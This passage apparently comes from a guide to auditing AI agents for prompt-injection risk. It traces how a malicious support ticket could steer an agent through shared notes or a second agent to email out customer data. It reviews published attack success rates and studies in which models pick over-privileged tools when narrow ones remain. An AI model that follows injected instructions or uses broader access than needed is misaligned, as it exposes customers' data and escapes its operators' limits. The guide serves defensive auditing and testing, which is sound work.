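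Memory can create paths between sessions that appear separate. Even if the company starts a fresh session for each ticket, one customer's ticket can affect another's if the harness lets the model save notes for later sessions. A malicious ticket can leave an instruction in the notes, and the agent will read it while working for someone else. Shukla and colleagues look for this by flagging any place where a program saves information for a wider group of users or sessions than it should. The graph needs to include the notes as a data store, with edges from the tool that writes them and to whatever reads them.

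Every mistake in the inventory also carries over into the graph. If `search_customers` secretly sends each query to an analytics company, the auditor will not draw an edge for that effect. Shi and colleagues found undeclared effects of this kind in public tools.

### Permissions spread across several agents

An operator can pass the three-part rule for every agent and still have a path that runs through two of them. Suppose the company takes `fetch_url` and `send_email` away from the support agent and lets it write internal notes on tickets instead. A second agent reads the notes and emails customers about progress. The support agent now has untrusted text and private data but no way out. The second agent can send email, but it appears to read only the company's own notes. Together they give a stranger this path:

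ticket text → `read_ticket` → `search_customers` → internal note → second agent → email

To find it, the auditor has to draw both agents in the same graph, with the notes as a data store between them. Wang and colleagues describe a similar program in which one agent searches the web and can hand work to another that sends email, and the two share a stored conversation. Ordinary code analysis could miss the connection, because neither agent calls the other the way one function calls another. AgentFlow recognises such links in five common frameworks. It found 238 risky routes from prompts to tools in 5,399 agent programs.

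In a large company, source code isn't always available for every agent, but permission records often are. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to analyse these records. Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can send each other messages. Parisel treats messages as two-way even when one agent only delegates work to the other, because the reply can carry instructions back.

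Not every meeting counts as influence. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with divisions at the top, then departments, teams and individual resources, and measures how far apart two resources are:

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. *F* is a weight between 1 and 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. Two highly sensitive resources in different divisions have *D* = 0 and *F* = 1.75, so their distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. Two such resources in different departments of one division have *D* = 1, so their distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219.

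When two agents share a resource, the analysis takes the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. For agents that exchange messages, it compares all the actions of both. If the result reaches the company's chosen threshold, the analysis draws an arrow of influence from the first agent to the second.

The last step is to look for harmful arrangements among the connected agents. In one, an agent has the authority to approve access for another agent that it also influences. In another, an agent can influence the agent that approves its requests. In a third, a chain of influence connects areas the company meant to keep apart, such as finance and production.

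Parisel analyzes an invented company with ten agents. One agent requests the release of a financial resource, and another decides whether to grant it. The requester can write to the queue of evidence that the decider reads, so it may be able to persuade the decider to approve the request. Both agents stay within the company's limit for individual agents, and a review of each agent separately would have passed them.

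The method has not been tested on a real company, and it requires a lot of preparation. Somebody has to draw the tree, grade the resources and record which approvals unlock what. The analysis also doesn't account for timing or the order in which the agents work. Any path it finds is therefore a reason to investigate, as Parisel acknowledges.

The threshold can hide leaks within a team. In Parisel's example, two resources in the same team are never more than about 0.016 apart, far below the chosen threshold of about 0.219. If the support agent and the email agent used only their own team's resources, the analysis would drop the connection between them, and the path through the notes would disappear. An auditor looking for leaks should set the threshold to zero, which keeps every meeting.

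### What theory says about the search

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a related problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They described a system's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has for that thing. Commands check whether certain rights are present, then add or delete rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. A right "leaks" if a command adds it to a cell that didn't have it.

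They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a right can leak. The proof uses a table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row stands for one square of the tape, and rights stand for the symbols and the machine's current state. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and earlier work had shown that no algorithm can predict this for every machine.

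This sounds worse for auditors than it is. The result rules out one method that works for all systems, and Harrison and colleagues stress that a particular system may still be easy to decide. The imitation also needs an unlimited supply of new rows, because the tape has no end. Without commands that create anything, the question becomes decidable, though it may take an impractically long time for a large system. (The paper's mathematics is not flawless. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, report two errors, one of them in a proof about systems whose commands each perform a single operation.)

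None of the support agent's four tools creates an account, grants a right or adds another tool. The table of permissions stays the same while the agent works, so the search described above always finishes. An agent that can install MCP servers or edit its own access policy could later do things that a graph of its current tools doesn't show. To account for this, the auditor can list "gains a new tool or right" as a harmful outcome. If the search finds a path to it, the auditor should report that path first and treat the rest of the graph as provisional.

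Whether a program can gain a given right can be decided quickly in the more restricted take-grant model, where rights move only by fixed rules. A program with the "take" right over another can copy that program's rights, and one with the "grant" right can give that program its own rights. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a test whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the system. Bishop explains in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that the test is this fast even if programs can create new objects without limit. It is fast because the rules are fixed in advance, whereas Harrison and colleagues let each system have its own commands. An auditor can rely on the test only where rights move by these rules, and a cloud policy with many denials and conditions may not fit them.

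Both results are about rights, but a stranger can rob the support company without gaining any rights. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) extends the take-grant model to cover cases where a user obtains information without gaining the right to read it. In one example, a user named Baker has no right to read Charlie's file, but Charlie copies it into a mailbox that both can use, and Baker reads the copy.

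One of their rules, called "pass", describes the support agent almost exactly. If *y* can read *z* and write to *x*, then information can move from *z* to *x*. Here *y* is the agent, *z* is the customer database and *x* is the stranger's mailbox. Bishop and Snyder proved that when all the rights are fixed, a simple search can determine whether information can get from one place to another, again in time proportional to the size of the graph. If the agent's tools are fixed, the search is therefore easy for an auditor, and the hard part is drawing the graph correctly.

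Bishop also distinguishes "safe" from "secure". A model is safe if no forbidden transfer is possible in it, and a system is secure only if its model is safe and the system implements the model correctly. If the company limits `search_customers` to the author's own record, the support agent's graph may be safe. The system would still not be secure if a bug made the tool ignore that limit when the search term is blank, because a stranger could then get the whole database.

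## Exploitability: what an inventory can and cannot establish

The audit searches the graph for a path to each harmful outcome on the company's list. Finding no path means the outcome can't happen if several other things are also true, but an audit can check those only in part. Finding a path doesn't establish that the agent is exploitable, meaning that an attacker can bring about the outcome in practice, with the model and guards as deployed. That would take evidence about the attacker, the model and the guards, and an inventory supplies little or none of it. An operator is still likely to read either result as conclusive.

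### When the search finds no path

The support agent's service account has no right to issue refunds, so the graph has no path from a stranger's ticket to a refund. Set out in full, the argument that a ticket can't cause a refund is:

1. The inventory is complete. It includes every tool the agent can use, every input it reads and every credential its tools rely on.
2. Each tool does only what the inventory records.
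3. The systems behind the tools enforce permissions as written.
4. Nothing relevant has changed since the auditor looked.
5. The graph of this inventory has no path from an outsider's text to a refund.
6. Therefore an outsider's text can't cause a refund by these means.

If the inventory is complete and accurate, the graph contains every route that information can take through the agent. It may also contain routes that information can't actually take, but these can only cause false alarms. So if a search of the graph finds no dangerous routes, the agent has none.

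None of the premises is about the model. The graph already includes every path open to a model that does whatever a stranger asks, so a model that is easier to manipulate can't add one. An attack test can't give this assurance, because even if 1,000 hidden instructions fail, the next one may still work.

The conclusion says "by these means" because the graph leaves out other means. For example, an employee might read a ticket and decide to issue a refund by hand, or a thief might steal a different account's key.

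Conclusions drawn from an inventory can rest on false premises. An agent may have tools that no server lists, descriptions may not match the code, and either can change after the audit. Auditors may also wrongly assume that access controls work. An auditor might record that a remote server requires an OAuth login, and the server's published settings might match, but the login could still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 such servers and found that 96.6% had flaws in the way they let clients register themselves. Many of the flaws could lead to account takeover. An inventory would have recorded the login requirement on every one of these servers as a barrier. The sample probably overstates the problem, because the researchers could test only servers that accept self-registration and had to leave out 316 with strict corporate access controls.

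Small doubts about the premises also add up. If *d*₁ to *d*₄ are the auditor's probabilities that each of the first four premises is false, then

P(the conclusion is true) ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + *d*₄)

If the auditor has a 5% doubt about each of the four premises, they can be at least 80% confident that a ticket can't cause a refund, even if the doubts are related. The true figure may be higher, because a false premise doesn't always make the conclusion false. For example, if the auditor overlooked a tool that only checks the weather, that tool still can't issue refunds. In any real audit the 5% figures would be judgements, but even if each premise is very likely, the conclusion may not be, because the doubts can add up.

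Some claims rest on weaker assumptions than others. The payment system refuses refunds from the service account regardless of which tool sends the request, so a tool that the auditor missed would also fail if it used that account. The auditor therefore needs to find every credential that can issue refunds, but not every tool. The log also shows that the payment system has refused the agent's past attempts, which is direct evidence that it enforces the restriction.

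The search also finds no path to `delete_customer`, but here the service account does have the right to delete. Only the harness's list of offered tools prevents a deletion, so one overlooked tool that can run commands might be enough to get around it. The results show "no path" for both refunds and deletions, but the auditor has much better reason to trust the result for refunds.

### When the search finds a path

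The argument from a path is much shorter:

1. There is a path from a stranger's ticket to a stranger's mailbox, and it can carry customers' details.
2. Therefore the agent is exploitable.

A path in the inventory shows that the agent's tools and permissions would let data out, but it doesn't prove that an attacker can make the agent take that path. Proving that requires three more premises: an attacker can put text where the agent will read it, the model will follow the text far enough to make every call on the path, and the guards will let those calls through.

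For a single attempt, the chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(the model reads the text) × P(the model complies, once it has read the text) × P(the guards let the calls through, once the model complies)

Suppose that half of malicious tickets reach the agent because staff handle the rest themselves, that the model obeys 4% of those it reads, and that the employee who approves outgoing emails misses half of the bad ones. The chance that a malicious ticket succeeds is then 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. These numbers are invented, and the auditor could not correct them using the support company's inventory. A different model might obey 0.1% or 40% of the malicious tickets it reads, and the lists of tools and permissions would be the same.

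### What an attacker can reach

The graph labels an input "outsider" if a stranger can write any of it. Researchers who measure prompt injection often apply a stricter test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation by Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, which used 85 recorded sessions of coding agents and personal assistants. Gray Swan counted a place as a possible injection point only if arbitrary malicious actors could reasonably reach it and it had room for text of any length. The support form passes on both counts. A customer's name field with a limit of 40 characters would fail the second, although the graph would give it the same label. (A short field is not harmless. It may have room for a brief instruction or a link.)

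Knowing that a server is open to anyone doesn't establish how much harm an attacker could do through it. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of 7,973 remote servers had no authentication. An inventory would list all of these as open, including both harmless demonstrations and one server that exposed customer records. The researchers don't report how many of the open servers they sampled, so readers can't calculate from the study what share are dangerous.

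The path and the missing login were almost enough to show that the customer-records server was exploitable, because a stranger could call its tools directly, without having to mislead a model or get past a harness. A path is weaker evidence of exploitability when the outcome depends more on the model's choices.

### Same tools, different choices

Even without an attacker, two models with the same tools can use them very differently. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated cases, each with a task and six tools. Any of the tools could complete the task, but three had narrow rights and three had broader ones. In a case like theirs, a model asked a question about a calendar can use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that also opens the user's emails and files.

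Each model had up to five turns, and its calls to the narrow tools could fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice of tool *t_h* at step *i* as over-privileged if

there is a tool *t_l* in *U_i* with *p*(*t_l*) < *p*(*t_h*)

where *p* is a tool's level of privilege and *U_i* is the set of tools that would do the job and that the model has not yet ruled out. In practice, a case counted against a model if it used a broad tool while at least one narrow tool was still untried.

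Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights are public, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The published breakdown by risk type implies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 14 of the 544 cases, or 2.6%. An auditor who inspected only the tools and permissions would have written the same report for all eleven models.

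More than 90% of GPT-5.2's over-privileged choices followed an ordinary fault. It chose a broad tool immediately in 5 cases, after one narrow tool failed in 13, and after two failed in 35. An agent that has not used a powerful tool for months may therefore start using it when a database becomes unreliable.

The results don't measure how the models respond to attacks, because nobody tried to mislead them. They don't measure harm either, since a broad tool can complete a task without harming anyone. A model that rarely picks such a tool by itself might still use one if instructed to in a ticket. An auditor also can't use a model's record of refusing harmful requests as a substitute for measuring its choice of tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training to refuse such requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged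 choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate of over-privileged choices fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.

The rate for a given model also varies between tests. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same libraries of skills and tools for email, online shopping and file management. The models failed in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases when they had to choose a skill, and in 45.2% to 66.6% when they had a skill and had to choose tools that stayed within it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had done so well in the other study, failed 40.3% of the time on skills and 56.8% on tools.

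The two studies use different tasks and scoring. Li and colleagues deliberately made the broad options convenient, for instance by requiring fewer details from the model, and some of their requests left unclear how much the user wanted. They also counted empty or unreadable answers as failures, which accounts for 22.8 percentage points of GPT-5.4's 66.6% rate. An auditor shouldn't copy a model's rate from either study into a report on another agent.

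### Same scenarios, different models and guards

Attack tests show the same pattern. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes an evaluation of agents that use a web browser, with 129 scenarios containing attacks by professional red-teamers and ten attempts in each. Anthropic ran its models in the harness of its product Claude Cowork, first without the product's safeguards, then with a set called auto mode, which checks text from tools for injected instructions and blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

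| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Successful attempts with auto mode | Scenarios broken with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

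Without safeguards, success rates differ between models by a factor of more than 30. For Opus 4.8, the safeguards alone reduced the rate from nearly one attempt in three to a single success in 1,290 attempts. An auditor who knew only the tools and permissions could not have predicted either difference.

The 31.5% doesn't describe the product as Anthropic sells it, because Claude Cowork always runs with at least some safeguards. The zeros are also limited evidence. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, the rule of three means that no successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3/129, or about 2.3% of scenarios. The sample wasn't random, and Anthropic was testing its own models.

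Guards also work better in some settings than in others. Anthropic tested the checks on incoming text separately, using Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade. The checks cut the rate of successful attempts from 7.03% to 2.09% when Opus 4.8 worked on code with extended thinking, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% when it operated a computer through the screen.

The same setting can make an agent less vulnerable in one environment and more vulnerable in another. Extended thinking lets a model reason at length before it acts. In the coding tests, turning it on lowered the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03%. In the browser, it raised the share from 17.8% to 31.5%. An operator could change this setting without altering the agent's tools or permissions.

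Tests with outside attackers also give a wide range of results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. The type of model and its training mattered more than its general ability, so an operator can't assume a more capable model will be harder to mislead.

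These rates could be too high for the support agent, because the competitors could see the whole conversation, whereas someone who fills in a support form sees at most the reply. They could also be too low, because an attack counted only if it also met rules about concealment, and a thief may not care whether the company notices afterwards. NIST, the US standards body whose AI centre helped publish the results, considers such competitions a unique way to assess security under pressure from attackers.

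iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives an even wider range from Gray Swan's own tests. Within 15 attacks, the chance of a success was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores harder to inflate, but it also makes them harder for an operator to check.

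### Why a published rate doesn't transfer

Copying a model's score from such a table into the audit report would be a mistake, even if the score were accurate, because the score depends on the particular test as well as on the model.

According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan trained the Shade attacker against Claude models, so the attacker may be better at misleading those models than others. The evaluation also replays a recorded session up to the injection and then hands it to a new model, and this handover can make the new model behave oddly. In a separate comparison, Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards.

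Developers don't measure the same things either. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the safety documents of four companies. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 covered injection in four settings. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 covered one, connections to outside services, and used known attacks. Google had published no injection results for the Gemini 3 models. If an operator ranked the four companies on these documents, the ranking would mostly reflect differences in their tests.

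Tests that use known attacks can become less informative, because developers can train against those attacks. AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example of a test that keeps the tools the same and varies the model or the guards. In the original results, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and a detector reduced this to 8%. Those figures are now only of historical interest. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described the commonly used robustness tests as saturated, meaning that OpenAI's latest models do so well on them that the scores no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic has retired one benchmark for the same reason, and warns that a model can do well on a fixed set of attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones.

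A published attack success rate can still help an operator choose between models if one tester ran them all under the same conditions. To learn how often attacks succeed against the support agent, someone has to attack it or a copy with the same model version, tools, settings and guards.

### One per cent, a hundred times

Even a low rate may not be reassuring, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

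1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At the invented rate of 1% per ticket, the chance of at least one success is just under 10% after ten tickets, about 50% after 69, and about 63% after a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634). The inventory does not change as tickets are sent. Anyone can fill in the support form, so sending a hundred tickets would take an attacker very little effort.

A better guard increases the number of tickets an attacker needs roughly in proportion to the drop in the attack's success rate. If the guard cuts that rate from 1% to 0.1% per ticket, the attacker needs about 1,000 tickets instead of 100 to have the same 63% chance of at least one success. This improvement matters much more if somebody would notice 1,000 strange tickets.

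Real attempts are rarely independent, and published results show how far off the formula is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for a model from late 2025 after several different numbers of attempts. Anthropic gives similar figures for newer models, in one case using attacks from a public competition.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
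|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks from a competition | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, and the last row shows why. Anthropic's attacker made 2,800 attempts, 200 in each of 14 scenarios. The 0.54% success rate is about 15 successes, all in the same scenario. Attacks therefore succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario, with no success that the test could detect in the other 13. Further attempts in those 13 would not have mattered much, however many were made, but an average across all 14 doesn't show this.

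If scenario *i* has its own success rate *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ over all the scenarios. This is never more than 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the average success rate, and it is much less when a few vulnerable scenarios account for most of the successes.

The average success rate of 0.54% per attempt offers an operator limited reassurance, because the operator's particular agent may be like the weak scenario. At that scenario's rate of 7.5%, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, compared with about 5% at the average rate.

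The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment without safeguards. When it controlled a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Two other things could make the true chance higher or lower than the formula gives. Attackers learn from failures, so their later attempts may be better than their first. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice and block the attacker. An auditor who has measured a 1% success rate on the agent itself can report "about 63% over 100 attempts", but should add "if attempts are independent".

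### How software suppliers report the same gap

Software suppliers have a similar problem. When a scanner finds a library with a known vulnerability in a product, customers ask whether the product is exploitable. Often it isn't, because the product never runs the vulnerable part of the library.

A supplier can answer with a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable record that marks a product as "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation" for one vulnerability. In 2022 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published five standard reasons for "not affected". They separate whether the faulty code is present, whether the product runs it and whether an attacker can control it. Each has a rough counterpart in an audit of the support agent.

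| Reason for "not affected" | What it means for software | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product doesn't include the library | The agent has no tool for the action |
| Vulnerable code not present | The library is there, but without the faulty part | The tool exists, but its code can't do the harmful thing |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The product never runs the faulty part | The harness doesn't offer the tool, or the account lacks the right |
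| Vulnerable code can't be controlled by an adversary | An attacker can't influence it in the way the attack requires | No text from outsiders can reach the tool through the model |
| Inline mitigations already exist | Built-in protection prevents the attack | A guard blocks every such call |

An audit that reads tool lists, code and policies can support the first three if the premises about completeness, enforcement and change hold. The graph gives evidence for the fourth. The last depends on the kind of guard. A line of code that always sets the recipient to the company's own address can prevent an email to a stranger, and an auditor can read that line. A filter that stops nearly all attacks in a test doesn't meet the standard, because some attacks still get through.

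The comparison is limited because an agent's model selects tools as it works and can call any offered tool at any point. In most other software, an engineer can trace the conditions under which the faulty code runs. An auditor therefore can't treat `send_email` as out of reach just because a particular job doesn't require it. For an agent, a tool is "not in the execute path" only if the harness or the permissions block its use.

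The status "affected" doesn't require proof that anyone has exploited the product. It calls for a recommended remedy, which an auditor can also give for a path. The support company can limit `search_customers` to the ticket author's own record without first proving that an attacker could use a ticket to steal another customer's. "Under investigation" suits a path that depends on an untested guard, since calling that path "affected" or "not affected" would be a guess.

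### What the report may claim

The table applies these distinctions to sentences that might appear in the support company's audit report.

| Claim | May the report make it? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| "On 3 March, the server declared these seven tools to the agent's credential." | Yes | The auditor has saved the server's full reply. |
| "In the sessions we examined, the harness offered five of them." | Yes | The report identifies the sessions. |
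| "The service account's policies allow it to delete customers, although the harness doesn't offer that tool." | Yes | The auditor has checked every policy and limit that applies. |
| "There is a path from ticket text to an outside mailbox that could carry customers' details." | Yes | The report gives each step and names the guards, and doesn't call the path an exploit. |
| "A stranger's ticket can't cause a refund through this agent." | Conditionally | The report states the premises, how the auditor checked each one and on what date. |
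| "The agent can't reveal one customer's record to another." | Conditionally | The company has closed every path to that outcome, and someone has read the code that does it. |
| "About 1% of attacks succeed against this agent." | Conditionally | Someone has attacked this agent or a faithful copy, and the report describes the attacks and the guards. |
| "An attacker has a 63% chance of success over 100 attempts." | Conditionally | The 1% comes from such a test, and the report states that the sum assumes independent attempts. |
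| "The agent is exploitable, because a path exists." | No | The path gives no evidence that the model would comply or that the guards would fail. |
| "The agent is secure, because its model resists 98% of attacks in a published test." | No | The test used other tools, guards and settings, and an attacker can try more than once. |
| "The agent is not exploitable." | No | The audit covers only the outcomes on the company's list and the routes in its inventory. |

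## Who may authorise tests on a live agent

Measuring how well the support agent resists attacks means attacking it, which requires permission. The support company can authorise an attack on its own systems, but the agent's work also involves systems outside the company. A hidden instruction in a ticket goes to a model that another company may run, and it could make the agent send a request to a third party's website or email a customer.

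### Whose consent the support company needs

A test needs permission from whoever controls each system it will act on. It can also harm people who control none of those systems, such as customers whose records are in the database. The table assumes that the company rents its model, its cloud machines and some of its tools.

| Party | Part in the support agent | Can the support company consent for it? |
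|---|---|---|
| The support company | Controls the harness, the tickets and the customer database | Yes, through a manager with authority over all of them |
| Model provider | Runs the model that will read the attack | No. Its terms may already allow the test, and if they don't, the company has to ask |
| Tool vendors | Run the email service, the payment system and perhaps the MCP server | No. Each vendor can consent only for its own systems |
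| Cloud host | Runs the machines behind the server and the database | No, but hosts commonly publish rules for tests by their customers |
| Other tenants (customers of the same host or vendor) | Share machines or software with the company | No. The company may not even know who they are, so the test has to stay out of anything they share |
| Website owners | Receive the requests that `fetch_url` sends | No |
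| Customers and other people who get the agent's emails | Appear in the database and the tickets, or receive messages | No. The company can use invented customers instead |
| Support staff | Use the agent and may approve its emails | Partly. The company directs their work, but a test that deceives them needs a good reason |

The manager of the support desk may have no authority over the customer database, even within the same company. The tester should find out who controls each system before accepting anyone's signed authorisation.

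The developer of a product usually can't consent for the people who run it. Parallel Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill Debate* (2022) records this objection to a proposed legal defence for people who test connected devices. The speaker pointed out that UK law requires authorisation from the person entitled to control access, and many of these devices are in other people's homes and offices. In the same way, if the support company runs an MCP server that somebody else wrote, the author's permission for researchers to attack the code doesn't cover the company's copy.

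Permission for one act doesn't extend to others. The public may use the support form to send tickets about parcels and refunds, but that doesn't permit them to send instructions meant to take over the agent through the same form.

### Research ethics and the customs of scanning

Researchers who study the internet often can't ask everyone they affect. The best-known ethical guidance for them is *The Menlo Report* (2012), which adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to medical and behavioural research, to computing. According to *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, the US Department of Homeland Security set up the commission behind it in 2010, after ethical failures by computer security researchers. It has four principles:

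- Respect for Persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, normally by getting their informed consent. It extends to people who are not the subject of the research but whom it affects through their computers.
- Beneficence means avoiding harm where possible and weighing the likely harms against the likely benefits.
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly, so that researchers don't pick subjects merely because they are easy to reach.
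- Respect for Law and Public Interest means checking which laws apply, being open about methods and answering for the results.

In the support company's test, Respect for Persons is the reason to use invented customers, and Justice is a reason not to aim every attack at the newest trainee. The principles don't include a formula for resolving conflicts between them, and the person applying them may have a stake in the answer. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, note that pressure to publish, win grants and get tenure can conflict with ethical care. That is a good reason to have somebody else review the plan.

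An internet scan sends a small request to a very large number of addresses to find out what is running there. A scanner can cover every address in IPv4, the older and smaller of the internet's two address systems, in under an hour, so asking each owner for permission first is impractical. Researchers instead try to make the scan harmless and easy to refuse. They limit the rate of requests, publish a page that explains the project and gives a contact address, and stop scanning anyone who objects.

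These customs make most sense for requests that only identify the service a machine offers, because they place almost no burden on its owner. The customs do much less to justify requests that use the service, and they weren't designed for requests that attack it. An MCP handshake fits them fairly well, but a tool call doesn't.

### United States law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American hacking law, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation but never defines "authorisation". It therefore doesn't settle whether someone who leaves a server open has authorised everyone to use it. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says the missing definition has caused courts many problems (quoted in Bradbury, *Hacking the CFAA*).

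In May 2022 the US Department of Justice announced a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. According to the announcement, which Legal News reproduced, the person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The work must be designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and the findings must serve primarily to make that class of machines or services, or their users, safer. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) adds that the evidence must show that the person both did such research and intended to.

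The policy guides prosecutors but doesn't change the statute. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) reports legal experts' warnings that researchers can't use the policy as a defence in court and that it doesn't protect them from civil suits. A company could still sue a researcher who damaged its database. The department has archived the announcement with a warning that the information may be outdated, so anyone who plans to rely on the policy should read the current Justice Manual, the handbook for federal prosecutors.

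This matters little for the support company as long as the test stays on its own systems. It becomes important if the agent follows an instruction to a third party's server, because the company's signature doesn't authorise access there.

### The United Kingdom and Portugal

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* exists to protect computer material from unauthorised access or modification. According to Raywood's *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums*, a person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it is. Under this test, a researcher who means no harm but knows that the owner hasn't agreed could still be guilty.

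Prosecutions of researchers appear to be rare. Raywood reports that lawyers told the security company NCC Group that its own risk was small. But a court convicted one security practitioner, Daniel Cuthbert, under the Act, and the law can cause trouble even without a conviction. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* describes how police came to a Belfast consultant's door after someone wrongly linked his research to the 2017 WannaCry attack.

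Campaigners want a statutory defence, which would let an accused researcher argue in court that the work was legitimate. Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, argued for one in *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue* in January 2026 and complained that the government had been reviewing the Act since 2021. Peers had proposed such a defence as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. They withdrew it at committee stage, which the CyberUp Campaign's *CMA Amendments to Crime and Policing Bill withdrawn at Committee Stage* describes as normal, and brought it back in March. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records the main objection, that a defence could help people with malevolent intent escape conviction.

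In May 2026 the government announced that a National Security Bill would include reform of the Computer Misuse Act (CMA). That summer, the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described this Bill as forthcoming. (The National Security (State Threats) Bill is separate. According to MI5 (2026), it became law in July and deals with hostile activity for foreign states.) The promise of reform gives testers no legal defence, so a tester in Britain should get permission from whoever controls access to each system.

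Portugal has gone further. A 2025 decree protects good-faith security work even if the researcher had no explicit permission, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026). To qualify, researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They may not use harmful methods, such as installing malware or flooding a service with traffic. They must also respect the integrity of any data they find and delete it within ten days of the fix.

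Other EU countries have their own rules, and people sometimes disagree about what those rules protect. CyberUp lists Germany among the countries that already protect researchers, but *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German informatics society, still called for changes to the law in August. A researcher who scans servers in twenty countries can't assume that the most generous law will apply.

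### Provider terms, bounties and safe harbours

A company can give permission in advance through its terms of service, a bug bounty or a research safe harbour. Each has gaps that matter for agents, because an attack on an agent can involve several companies.

Model providers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get round their safeguards, which is close to what an injection test does, though some make exceptions for approved testing. The support company should look for a clause that covers attacks on its own application. If there isn't one, it should ask the provider. Otherwise the provider might mistake the test for abuse and suspend the account, and the live agent would stop working for everyone.

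SC Magazine reports that, with a narrow exception, the US Justice Department won't charge someone with exceeding authorised access merely for breaking a contract or policy that sets conditions on that access. The provider can still close the account or sue.

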